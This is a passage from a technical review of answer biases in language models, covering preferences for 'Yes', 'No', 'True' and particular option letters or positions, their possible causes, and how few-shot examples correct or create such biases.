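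Braun also concludes that the models favour the word "No" whatever it means, because "No" became more common in the "disagree" wording too for four of the five models. This doesn't seem to follow, because Braun compares those answers with the neutral count for the second option, but "No, I don't disagree" is equivalent to the first. Against the first option's count, "No" was less common than expected in every model. The "agree" and "disagree" wordings are also opposites, so a model without a preference should say "No" to half of the questions in the two sets combined. GPT-4o did so 51% of the time, while the other four did so between 35% and 40% of the time and therefore leaned toward "Yes".

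The count for the second option rose in both wordings. The published counts fit two explanations. The models may tend to reject claims put to them. Or the neutral question may be the biased one, since it always listed the same option first and a preference for first place would have inflated that option's count.

Braun found no clear pattern in the other two languages. In German, for instance, the yes/no form more than doubled the negative answers of Llama-3.1-8B but cut those of GPT-4o by 24%. Each of these languages had only one task, so it's hard to say whether the language or the task made the difference.

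Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, offer better evidence for a lean toward the word "No". They put the same questions to four instruction-tuned models in a yes/no form and as a choice between two statements. For each form they computed Δ, the accuracy on items where the negative answer is correct minus the accuracy on the others, and their bias score is half the difference:

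NBS = ½ (Δ_yes/no − Δ_choice)

A model that merely doubts the claims would have a high Δ in both forms, so subtracting one Δ from the other would cancel the effect of that doubt. In the initial test on multi-step reasoning questions, Δ was consistently higher in the yes/no form. This extends an earlier report of the same bias in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (2024), which turned reasoning benchmarks into yes/no questions.

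The bias was strongest on questions where the model had responded that it didn't know the answer when asked in another format. A fixed prior would produce this pattern, as it would with letters. Supplying relevant text or an "I don't know" option generally reduced the bias, while step-by-step reasoning tended to increase it. But Huang found that reasoning reduced the largest biases toward "no" on moral dilemmas, so the effect of reasoning probably depends on the model and the task.

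Models also seem to give more negative answers when they answer "Yes" or "No" than when they rate statements on a scale. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), average support for a set of value statements was 74.5% on the scale and 60.7% with "Yes" or "No". Because "No" meant opposition in that condition, the drop could come from a bias toward the word or from a greater readiness to oppose.

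### Scoring a model by its weaker side

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". For example, if someone will probably be at a party, it follows that they might be there, but not the reverse. Half of the question forms ask whether a conclusion holds and half ask whether it fails to hold, so "Yes" is sometimes the right answer for an invalid inference.

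They compute accuracy separately on items where "Yes" is correct and items where "No" is correct. Accuracy on "Yes" items minus accuracy on "No" items gives a signed bias, and they call the lower of the two accuracies the competence floor. An invented example shows why they prefer this floor to overall accuracy. The last column is for a test in which "Yes" is correct 80% of the time.

| Model | "Yes" items | "No" items | Mean of the two | Lower of the two | Overall accuracy |
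|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Yes" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Strong "Yes" lean | 95% | 25% | 60% | 25% | 81% |
| No lean | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The unbiased model has the lowest overall accuracy. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for the two answers, is the same as that of the model with a strong lean. The lower of the two accuracies differs between these models, and random guessing gives 50% on it whatever the mix of answers.

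Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50% on this measure. Qwen3-0.6B had an overall accuracy of 54.8% but a floor of 9.5%, because it answered "Yes" to almost everything. Granite 3.2 8B favored "No", with an overall accuracy of 60.7% and a floor of 28.7%. By the signed measure, 15 models favored "Yes" and 14 favored "No", though some only barely. In three of the four families with several sizes, larger models tended to be less biased, though bias didn't fall steadily with size in any of them. In the fourth, DeepSeek-R1, larger models tended to be more biased.

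Negated questions cause part of the problem. "Yes" after a question like "Does it not follow that …?" can affirm either the conclusion or its denial. Huang and colleagues compared the opening "yes" or "no" of each reply with the rest of the sentence. Under a fixed reading of the opening word, the two conflicted in 31.3% of replies to negative questions and 3.3% of replies to plain ones. Hasan and colleagues score only the first word, and accuracy on "Does it not follow that …?" was 29.2%. This matters most for the strong models. Claude Opus 4.7 has a floor of 57.0%, but on questions without negation it got 89.2% of the valid inferences and 87.0% of the invalid ones right. Negation doesn't explain the extreme cases, though. On the plain questions, Qwen3-0.6B was right on 99.7% of valid inferences and 3.0% of invalid ones, while Gemma 4 E2B was right on 45.0% and 99.3%.

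The name "competence floor" is also somewhat misleading. The lower of the two accuracies equals their mean minus half the size of the bias, so a strong prior lowers it even when the model can tell the two kinds of item apart. In the invented true/false example with b = 2, moving the threshold from 0 to 2 raises the floor from 15.9% to 84.1%. A low floor therefore means that the uncorrected answers are unreliable, but it does not necessarily mean that the model has learned little.

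### Leans toward "True"

Vision-language models, which take an image along with the text, can clearly prefer "True". *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) uses 1,218 statements about where objects are in a picture, about half of them true. In one version, "true" is option A and "false" is option B, and the other version swaps them. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "true" 74% of the time in the original order and 98.5% in the swapped order, so it mostly favored the word "true" rather than a particular option letter.

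LLaVA-NeXT-7B chose "A" for 79% and 85% of the statements in the two orders, whether "A" stood for "true" or "false". If it had been tested only in the original order, it would have seemed to favour "true" even more than LLaVA-1.5-7B did. A third model, Idefics2-8B, had only a mild preference for "true", at 62% and 57%. Fine-tuning on other types of question can greatly strengthen the preference. After such training, most versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B said "true" 92% to 100% of the time in both orders. *Understanding Depth and Height Perception in Large Visual-Language Models* (2024) also reports that the accuracy of some open models fell sharply when every correct answer was "False".

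These results come from a different setup than the findings of a "No" lean. The models process images, the answer words are "true" and "false", and the task is to check a description instead of answering a question about a text. For text-only models, Bhatt and Ivanova cite work by Schoenegger and colleagues that found a "Yes" lean in forecasts, and the base models they tested themselves leaned toward "Yes" on bare questions about properties. But they measured only "Yes" and "No". "True" and "False" are different tokens and can have a different prior, so a researcher who plans to score a base model on true/false statements can't infer even the direction of its bias from these results.

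## Where the preferences come from

If researchers knew what causes an answer prior, they might be able to predict its direction in a new model without measuring it. The most popular explanation is that a model prefers words that are common in its training text. The evidence for this is good in small models that favour "A", but word frequency doesn't explain which answers many other models prefer. Researchers have tested the other proposed causes even less directly.

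### Common words

If a model had learned only overall word frequencies in pretraining, it would prefer the more common of two answers when the prompt gave no clue to the correct one. The log-odds between the two answers would be the natural logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, so a word ten times as common as the other would have a log-odds advantage of 2.3.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) named this preference common token bias in *Calibrate Before Use*. They asked GPT-3 to sort texts into 14 topics, with equal numbers of texts on each, and it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The correlation between the frequency of a topic's name and how often GPT-3 chose it was 0.67. This is fairly weak evidence. With 14 topics, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The frequencies came from Google Ngrams, a database of words in scanned books, rather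 than from GPT-3's training text. GPT-3 may also have chosen some names less often because they described their texts badly.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran a better test with letters. They put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a survey by the US Census Bureau, to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. A question such as "What is this person's sex?" has no correct answer when nobody has described the person, so little evidence competes with the prior. They defined A-bias as

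A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

where k is the number of options and P(A) is the probability of "A" averaged over different orders of the options. On a two-option question, an unbiased model scores 0 and a model that always answers "A" scores 0.5. All 43 models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give one answer to everything, and it was about as strong in tuned models as in base models.

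"A" was always the first option in this test. A follow-up on the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, MPT, Pythia and LLaMA models therefore assigned letters to places at random, collected 3,000 responses to each question, and averaged the probabilities by letter and by place. This design can separate token bias from position bias, which was difficult in the studies of knowledge tests. The preference for "A" was generally stronger than the preference for the first option, particularly in small models. Both preferences tended to be weaker in larger models, and position bias weakened more than token bias.

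"A" is also an English word that begins many sentences, and "I" begins even more. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced the label "B" with "I" and again randomized the letters and positions. Small models switched from favouring "A" to favouring "I". This fits the explanation that they favour letters that often begin sentences. If they had favoured "A" because it is the usual first label, they should have continued to do so.

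The result does not show whether a letter's frequency as a word or as a label matters. After "Answer:", a small model may be about to write "A person who…" or "I think…" rather than choose an option, but the scoring would still count the probability of "A" or "I" as support for that label. "I" is also common as a label because it is the Roman numeral for one.

They also tried labels that are about equally common in written English, such as "R", "S" and "N". The share of questions with a statistically significant letter bias fell somewhat, but all models still had one on most questions. With 3,000 responses per question, even a small bias is significant, so this doesn't tell us how much the preference weakened. Position bias became substantially more common in models of every size. Models may fall back on the order of the options when no label stands out. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer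 Positions?* (2026) similarly found that models writing their own multiple-choice questions had a much stronger tendency to put the correct answer first when the options had no letters.

### Models trained on the same text

Zheng and colleagues compared the four sizes of Llama and the three sizes of Llama 2 and found no consistent pattern of preferred letters within either family. If the frequencies in the training text determined the prior, models trained on the same text should favour the same letters. Chance variation between tests seems unlikely to explain the differences, because each model's preferences were moderately stable across subjects. Llama-30B, for example, leaned toward "A" and "B" on several benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues speculate that the preferences arise from interactions between the composition and order of the training data, the size of the model and its training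 settings.

This is strong evidence that frequency alone doesn't determine the preferred letter, but weaker evidence that frequency has no influence. Zheng and colleagues compared the combined effects of letter and position, so differences in position bias between models could hide a shared preference for "A". Their questions also had correct answers, and the larger models chose them more often.

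Letter frequency also can't easily explain a preference for "C", which Falcon-40B and GPT-3.5-turbo both had. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Jais, a model trained on Arabic and English, chose "C" on 49.0% of English questions, although "C" was the correct answer to only 21.9%, and chose "A" on 13.0%. A Qwen model's choices on the same questions closely followed the answer key. On the Arabic questions, Jais chose "C" 59.6% of the time under the main scoring method but 28.5% when only Latin letters counted, so part of the apparent preference depends on which tokens the evaluator includes.

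*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) compared models' preferences directly with word frequencies. Guo and Yuan showed five models some labelled sentences and asked for the label of a new one, using 20 pairs of label words, such as positive/negative, yes/no and circle/square. They call it label collapse when a model gives nearly every sentence the same label and its accuracy is close to chance. In 14 cases of collapse, one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other. The model favoured the more common word in seven of these cases, as many as would be expected by chance.

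The models' priors predicted the direction better. The log-odds score with no examples in the prompt pointed to the favoured word in 33 of 45 cases, and in 28 of 37 when the sentence was removed as well. Guo and Yuan conclude that the prior is internal to the model and not an effect of corpus frequency. But it could be both, because a model could have learned its internal prior from the frequencies in its training text. The two measurements do show that the preference usually exists before the model sees any examples.

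The sample is also small. With fourteen cases, even independent ones, the true rate could be anywhere between about 23% and 77%. Guo and Yuan also don't name the corpus behind their frequencies. In their follow-up with new words, the model's prior favoured the rarer word in seven of nine cases. This seems to be stronger evidence against the frequency account, but all nine cases came from two pairs, new/old and moral/immoral. When they tested four labels at a time, most models initially favoured the same word, such as "west" among the compass directions. Guo and Yuan suggest that frequency may be the cause of this agreement, but shared training text could also produce it for other reasons.

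Three of the five models in the main experiment are diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The other two are ordinary models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and only Qwen is a base model. Label collapse also occurs in ordinary models. With eight examples in alternating order, Llama 3 collapsed on 13 of the 18 pairs for which its answers were readable, and Qwen on 7 of 20. In the four-label test, the ordinary models agreed with the diffusion models on the favoured word at least as often as the diffusion models agreed with each other. Frequency may therefore be a poor predictor for ordinary models too. However, the seven-in-14 result pools all five models, so it is weak evidence about ordinary base models on their own.

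### What quizzes and answer keys would teach

A model could also learn how often each answer follows a question, from quizzes, exam keys and similar text. Suppose that "True" is the answer to a share q of the true/false questions in its training text. By Bayes' rule, the score of an ideal predictor would be

s(x) = log [P(x | True) / P(x | False)] + log [q / (1 − q)]

A pretrained model's score for an answer combines evidence from the question with an answer prior. This prior improves predictions on text like the training text but causes errors on a test with a different mix of answers.

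The training text would have to be very uneven to produce a strong prior this way, unless the model exaggerates the imbalance it learns. Without exaggeration, the prior of 2 in the earlier invented example would require "True" to be the answer 88% of the time. If "C" were correct in 30% of exam questions and "A" in 20%, the prior for "C" would be only 0.4 higher than the prior for "A".

None of the studies discussed here counts how often each letter, or "Yes" and "No", follows a question in a pretraining corpus. The closest, *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026), estimates how prevalent the texts of the options are, but doesn't measure which letter usually marks the correct one. It finds that the estimates vary with the corpus, and that the prevalence of the correct answer relative to the wrong ones only weakly predicts a question's difficulty.

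When a model writes its own multiple-choice questions, where it puts the correct answer is indirect evidence of what it has learned about quizzes. *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o put the correct answer at "B" or "C" about 80% of the time, and suggests that the model's training data may have had a similar imbalance. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* found that Llama models favoured "A" in two of the paper's three tasks, while nearly all models underused "D". These differences between models make it hard to infer what typical answer keys look like, and later training may also have affected where the models place correct answers.

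GPT-4o's bias was also weaker when it answered questions than when it wrote them. If both biases came from the same learned distribution of answer letters, one might expect them to be similar, but evidence about the correct option could outweigh that learned preference when the model answers.

Researchers have made similar guesses about "Yes". *First Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Flowchart Comprehension for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that some models overuse "Yes" because their training data contain too many affirmative answers, but it gives no counts. A general excess of "Yes" would not explain the negative answers that Braun found in English, the moderate lean toward "No" that Bhatt and Ivanova found on yes/no questions, or the strong biases in both directions that Hasan and colleagues found. Different base rates for different kinds of question could explain some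 of these results, but checking that would require counting the answers in the training text.

In Guo and Yuan's tests, both ordinary models labeled almost every sentence "yes" when the prompt contained eight examples in alternating order. "Yes" and "no" were only names for two categories, so the models weren't agreeing with a claim. With the labels "true" and "false", Qwen chose "true" only 58% of the time. A general preference for affirmative answers would not predict such a large difference between the two pairs of labels.

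*Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models* (2022) tested whether uneven answer keys in benchmarks explained the preferences of an older type of model. The first option was correct in 49.5% of the questions in one two-option benchmark and 51% in another, so the keys could not explain the bias.

*Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) reports that the fine-tuning examples affect both how strong the selection bias is and which options it favors. Pretraining data might have a similar effect, but fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions gives a model far more concentrated practice with answer letters than ordinary text does.

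### Statements seen in training

A model may also answer "True" because it has seen the statement before, or something close to it. McKenna and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested this by asking a model to judge whether one sentence (the premise) implied another (the hypothesis). For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas. They then kept each hypothesis but replaced the verb phrase in its premise with a random one, so this premise became "George Bush resided in Texas". The new premises almost never implied the hypotheses, so the researchers counted every positive answer as an error.

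McKenna and colleagues use the term attestation bias for a model's tendency to claim wrongly that a premise implies a hypothesis more often when the model considers the hypothesis true. To find out whether a hypothesis was familiar to a model, they asked it separately whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times as likely to make the error when it had called the hypothesis true as when it hadn't. The figure was 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for a larger model that the paper doesn't name. LLaMA-65B and the unnamed model had only been pretrained, so the bias doesn't depend on instruction tuning.

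The prompts always used "A" for a positive answer, so a token bias toward "A" could have raised the overall number of errors, but it can't easily explain why errors were more common for hypotheses that the model had labeled true. The measure of familiarity is less convincing, because McKenna and colleagues didn't search the training text, and a model can label a sentence true by inferring it from other facts. The experiment shows that models' judgments about the hypothesis override the premise, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis appeared in the training text.

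They also found that the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly claim an implication when the premise used a rarer expression than the hypothesis. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific claim often implies a more general one, as "sprint" implies "run". A model could therefore have learned to judge implication by word frequency, which often works, instead of by meaning. This differs from common token bias because it depends on the frequency of words in the sentences being judged, not in the answers.

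Attestation usually helps on an ordinary true/false test, because statements that appear in the training text are more often true than invented ones. But if most of the test's false statements also sound familiar, the average score for "True" will rise on both true and false items. A researcher who measures the prior as the average score on a balanced test would then find a lean toward "True", even if the model had no preference for the word itself.

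*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how familiar associations override a prompt. Suppose the prompt describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and asks whether this is Fermi or Einstein. The model may still answer "Einstein", because its training text links him so strongly to the theory and rarely mentions who did not formulate it. The paper proves, roughly, that the model follows the more common association if it is sufficiently more frequent in pretraining. But the proof assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two candidates, which excludes much of what a capable model would do.

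Hu and colleagues tested eight model configurations on similar pairs of scientists and found error rates from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many errors remained even when the model could answer separate questions about the relevant facts, which supports the claim that models sometimes fail to use information they contain. Hu and colleagues did not count the associations in any training corpus, so they haven't shown that frequency is the cause.

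### Causal attention

One possible cause of a pure position bias is causal attention, the rule in ordinary language models that each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. Information from an early token can reach the end of the prompt directly or through any of the tokens in between, so it has more routes than information from a later token. Word frequency can't explain a pure position bias, because the text of the first option changes from question to question.

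A toy example shows how this adds up. Suppose that a prompt has three tokens, and that in every layer each token takes an equal mixture of everything it can see. The last token then draws on the original tokens in these proportions:

| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 17.6% | 3.7% |

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves more generally that, with causal attention, the information in each token converges exponentially toward the first token as the number of layers grows. It also shows that the effect weakens if each token can attend only to a small window of recent tokens.

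Real networks have features that counteract this. Each layer adds its output to what a token already carries, so the token keeps some of its own information, and the network also receives information about token positions. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) analysed these effects together and found that a token's influence often follows a U shape, highest near the beginning and end of the prompt. This fits the earlier observation that models make less use of information in the middle of a long text.

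It is less clear what this means for a short multiple-choice question. The prompt usually begins with an instruction or the question, not option A. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) describes how the first few tokens of a sequence receive disproportionately high attention, but these tokens would normally come before the options. The last option is closest to the point where the model answers, so a U-shaped profile could favour either end of the list. It would not obviously favour "C", or explain why models with very similar architectures prefer different positions.

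The evidence for an effect of order is better when the list is very long. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models selected from as many as 160 candidates, and most of the models strongly favoured candidates near the front. The pattern remained when the numbering ran backwards, so a preference for low numbers can't explain it. The models' choices were similarly concentrated near the front, but their attention was distributed in considerably different ways. Causal attention may contribute to the preference, but we can't infer which option a model prefers directly from where it attends.

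*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that moving the correct answer changed the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B considerably but affected larger models much less. Asking models to think step by step also reduced the effect of position in almost all of them. If causal attention creates an initial bias, either training can largely remove it or stronger evidence for the correct option can outweigh it.

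### Failure to use the format

A small model may know something about the options without being able to connect them to their letters. One can write its log-odds score for two letters as

score = c × evidence + b

where c measures how well the model ties letters to options. If c is zero, the prior decides every answer, even if it is tiny. With b = 0.1, the model would give "A" a probability of just 52.5% against one rival, but it would choose "A" every time.

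This helps to explain why small models can do badly with letters but better with full option texts. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that it also explains the strong A-bias in small models. But weak evidence can't be the whole explanation, because they measured A-bias from probabilities rather than chosen answers. After they averaged over the orders of the options, base models of every size gave nearly uniform answers to the survey questions. The evidence was therefore close to zero for large models too. Since their A-bias was nevertheless smaller, b must have been smaller.

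A combination of the two accounts fits better. A larger model may treat "A" as a label, while a smaller one still gives it much of the probability it would have as the first word of a sentence. This would explain both the switch to "I" and the weaker A-bias in larger models. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but one could check whether small models that favour "A" continue with an ordinary sentence when allowed to write more.

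Other results suggest that models often don't treat the prompt as a choice between the permitted answers. Guo and Yuan had their five models write a label without seeing examples, using ten pairs of label words. In 47 of the 50 combinations of model and label pair, at least 98% of the outputs matched neither label. This is unsurprising because the prompts didn't list the labels, but comparing the two labels' probabilities would still have produced an apparent answer every time. Jais had a related problem even though its prompts listed the options. Its accuracy on English questions was 31.5% when it gave little probability to any of the answer letters and 41.1% otherwise. On Arabic questions the difference was only about two points.

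*Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* also links selection bias in fine-tuned models to a weak connection between letters and options. It found no fixed relationship between bias and model size during fine-tuning, so a larger model doesn't necessarily connect them better. The weak connection explains why a model's prior has so much influence on its answers, but it doesn't explain why the prior favors particular letters.

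### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could pretrain small models on copies of one corpus that differ only in their quizzes. In one copy, each of the four answer letters would be correct equally often. In another, they would reorder the options so that "D" was correct 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. If models learn their priors from answer keys, the log-odds of "D" against any other letter should rise by about 0.69 (ln 2). If the priors instead reflect how often each letter appears as a word in the whole corpus, reordering the options should have almost no effect, because quiz answers make up so little of the text.

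Researchers could also train several models on each copy of the corpus, using random starting values. Differences between models trained on the same copy would show how much of the preference is due to chance. Chance might also explain the disagreement within the Llama families. To test whether causal attention produces a position bias, researchers could put the correct answer in each position equally often and assign letters at random. A bias that remained would be more likely to come from the architecture, although other text in the corpus could still teach a model to favour items at the start of a list.

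None of the studies discussed here pretrained a language model on altered answer frequencies. Guo and Yuan acknowledge that their evidence about the source of the prior is observational, and that they don't know which properties of the training data cause it. They compared two separately pretrained diffusion models and found that, with twelve examples in blocks, one collapsed on six of ten pairs of opposites and the other on none. The models differed in training procedure as well as data, so this comparison can't identify the cause. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* comes closest to the proposed experiment by training small models on data with and without a position bias, but it doesn't test preferences for letters or for words such as "True".

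## What examples in the prompt correct, and what biases they add

Adding a few solved examples to a prompt often makes a base model treat it as a choice between the permitted answers when it otherwise wouldn't. The examples show which answers are allowed, such as "True" and "False", and the format for giving them. If both answers appear equally often, the examples also provide less basis for assigning one a much higher probability than the other. These cues can correct a prior without providing any information about which statements are true. But because the examples pair questions with answers, a model can also learn from them what "True" stands for in the task, such as a correct solution to a maths problem or the better of two replies.

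### Examples with random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, introduced a test that replaces the correct labels in the prompt's examples with random ones. This breaks the link between inputs and labels but leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. They used six language models, from GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to the base version of GPT-3 with 175 billion, and 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

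They then removed other parts of the examples. When random English words replaced the labels, models that predict the label from the text (the usual method) lost a further 5 to 16 points. When unrelated news sentences replaced the example texts, most models lost 3 to 16 points. Examples with only texts or only labels were about as bad as no examples, or worse. So the allowed answers, the kind of text and the format all matter, and on most of these datasets they matter more than correct labels.

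These results are limited evidence about answer priors. In the multiple-choice tasks, the models scored the texts of the options, so a preference for a letter could not affect the results. The classification scores are macro-F1, a measure that rewards balanced answers. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for each label, averaged over the labels. On a balanced test with two labels, a model that always gives the same answer scores 33%, while one that guesses at random scores 50%. Examples could therefore raise a model's score by 17 points just by stopping it from repeating one label, without helping it tell the classes apart. The published scores don't show how much of the benefit came from this effect.

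Correct labels also sometimes matter more than the averages suggest. On a set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, by nearly 14 points. Across five classification datasets, labels that were always wrong lowered its score by nearly 10 points. Min and colleagues note that several models were not significantly better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so bad labels could not lower those models' scores much.

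### The test on true/false questions

Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the test in January 2026 with newer base models and "True" or "False" as the answers. Llama 3.1 8B judged proposed solutions to school maths problems from GSM8K. Llama 3.1 70B judged whether one reply to a user was better than another (Alpaca), whether answers to questions that invite common misconceptions were true (TruthfulQA), and whether a man had written a blog post (Gender). The researchers randomly labelled half of the examples "True" and the other half "False".

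On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example raised accuracy well above zero-shot, to within a point of the accuracy with correct labels. Four randomly labelled examples added about 10 points on GSM8K and about 13 on TruthfulQA. On GSM8K, accuracy never exceeded about 61% with random labels, but with correct labels it kept rising up to 16 examples, reaching about 68%. On the Gender task, accuracy was significantly lower with randomly labelled examples than with none.

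They also tried drawing each label independently, and the results were similar. Four independent labels split evenly only 37.5% of the time, so an exact balance within each prompt doesn't seem to have been essential. The Alpaca result also suggests this, because a single example can't show that both answers are common. Its gain probably came from the format, the allowed answers or the kind of text.

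### How much of the gain comes from correcting a prior

Shrivastava and colleagues didn't measure the prior separately, so their results don't show how much of the gains over zero-shot came from removing bias. On GSM8K, for example, subtracting the 10-point gain from 61% gives a zero-shot accuracy of about 51%, which is close to guessing because the test has one right and one wrong solution for each problem.

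A prior alone could explain such low accuracy. Suppose that the scores of right and wrong solutions are normally distributed with the same spread, and that the model would get 61% right with the best threshold. A prior that shifted all the scores by 2.2 standard deviations would lower its accuracy to 51%, and it would give the same answer about 98% of the time. But a model that couldn't connect "True" with correct solutions at all could have about the same accuracy and equally lopsided answers. The AUROC of the zero-shot scores would be about 65% in the first case and 50% in the second. If it was already 65%, a better threshold could have done as much as the examples did. The 13 points on TruthfulQA are ambiguous in the same way.

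Correct labels add a further 7 points over random labels on GSM8K. Both kinds of prompt show the allowed answers, the format and a rough balance between the answers, so this gain must come mainly from the link between question and answer. But it may overstate how much the model learns from correct labels, because about half of the random labels are wrong and could mislead it.

Removing a prior can't explain the loss on the Gender task either. Zero-shot accuracy was already about 75%, and many correctly labelled examples raised it only to about 78%, so a misplaced threshold was probably lowering accuracy only slightly. Random labels may have led the model to treat the answer as unrelated to who wrote the post. Examples labelled with the model's own predictions, instead of at random, worked as well as correctly labelled ones.

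Results from Zheng and colleagues show roughly how much of the benefit of examples on lettered questions comes from correcting preferences for particular letters or positions. They tested nine base models on MMLU with no examples and with five correctly labelled ones. In the usual format, the five examples raised accuracy by 5.2 points on average. When the researchers averaged each model's answers over several orders of the options, which largely cancels these preferences, the examples raised accuracy by only 3.0 points. About two fifths of the benefit therefore appears to come from correcting these preferences, and the rest from other effects. The split is approximate because averaging over orders also removes some haphazard errors that the examples might have prevented.

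### Majority-label and recency bias

Examples can also create a bias. Zhao and colleagues identified two kinds in GPT-3. Majority-label bias is a preference for the answer that most of the examples have, and recency bias is a preference for answers near the end of the prompt. They showed both by testing the 2.7-billion-parameter version on SST-2, a balanced set of sentences from film reviews. The model strongly favoured whichever label was more common in the examples. It also strongly favoured "Negative" when two positive examples were followed by two negative ones. Recency bias outweighed majority-label bias when three positive examples were followed by one negative, and nearly 90% of the answers were "Negative".

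Some majority-label bias would be reasonable if the examples were a random sample of the test set. Suppose a predictor initially considers every share of positive reviews equally likely. After seeing three positives in four examples, it should expect a share of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or two thirds, which adds 0.69 to the log-odds of "Positive". But the order of a random sample carries no information about that share, so this reasoning can't justify recency bias, let alone a strong preference for "Negative" after three positives and one negative.

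The order of the examples in a prompt can by itself determine whether a model does well or poorly on a task. When Zhao and colleagues reordered one set of four examples, accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%. With one negative and one positive example, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative one came first and 51.3% when it came second.

Both biases also appeared when GPT-3 completed facts, such as where someone was born. With four examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated an answer from the examples, although only 24.7% should have. Later answers had more influence. GPT-3 overused the four example answers by 8.5, 8.3, 14.3 and 16.1 percentage points, from first to last. These figures add up to more than the overall excess of 25.5 points, so they must come from a different calculation.

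Much of the lost accuracy comes from a shift in the best threshold for choosing an answer. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered "Positive" far too often with one SST-2 prompt, but would have reached 94% accuracy if "Positive" had required a probability of 68% instead of 50%. In log-odds, that threshold is about 0.75.

Adding more examples doesn't reliably solve the problem in a small model. The table shows average accuracy over five sets of examples, which Zhao and colleagues neither balanced nor put in a particular order. AGNews has four news topics and DBPedia has 14 topics.

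| Task | GPT-3 size | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.7B | 57.2% | 67.3% | 59.1% | 54.0% |
| SST-2 | 175B | 71.6% | 93.3% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| AGNews | 2.7B | 44.7% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 50.8% |
| AGNews | 175B | 43.9% | 62.1% | 61.0% | 79.1% |
| DBPedia | 2.7B | 36.0% | 25.9% | 61.0% | 72.6% |
| DBPedia | 175B | 22.0% | 79.3% | 84.6% | 82.3% |

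The smaller model lost about 10 points on DBPedia when given one example, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the model repeating the example's label. The larger model gained 57 points from one example on the same task, so it evidently had a severe problem without examples that a single example mostly fixed. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, also found less majority-label bias in larger and instruction-tuned models in tests with four SST-2 examples.

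The bias still occurs in more recent models. *BiasICL* (2025) gave vision-language models a fixed number of examples before asking them to detect skin cancer or a collapsed lung in medical images, and varied the share of examples that were positive. The models diagnosed the condition more often as that share rose, and the relationship was mostly close to linear.

In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) found a less regular effect. They used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether a model's answer to a question about a video matched the reference answer. The judge read only text and replied "Yes" or "No". They kept the same 200 answers from each of two datasets and changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt.

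| Examples, "Yes" to "No" | Accepted, NExT-QA | Accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 to 2, first set | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 to 2, second set | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 to 1 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human judges | 56.5% | 63.5% |

An excess of "Yes" examples raised acceptance by 20 to 30 points, but an equal excess of "No" examples did not lower it. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased toward "Yes", so "No" examples must first cancel that bias. But with balanced examples, the judge accepted about as many answers as the humans did, which shows no such bias. Perhaps many rejected answers scored just below the threshold, while few accepted answers scored just above it. Shifting the scores up would then change many answers from "No" to "Yes", while shifting them down by the same amount would change few from "Yes" to "No".

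The evidence for the asymmetry also comes from only one set of examples for each skew, and the set with three "Yes" labels had a different mix of question types. Prompts with only one example support the upward effect. Acceptance rates on the two datasets were 5.1 and 7.4 points higher when that example was labeled "Yes" than when it was labeled "No".

### Biases that remain with balanced examples

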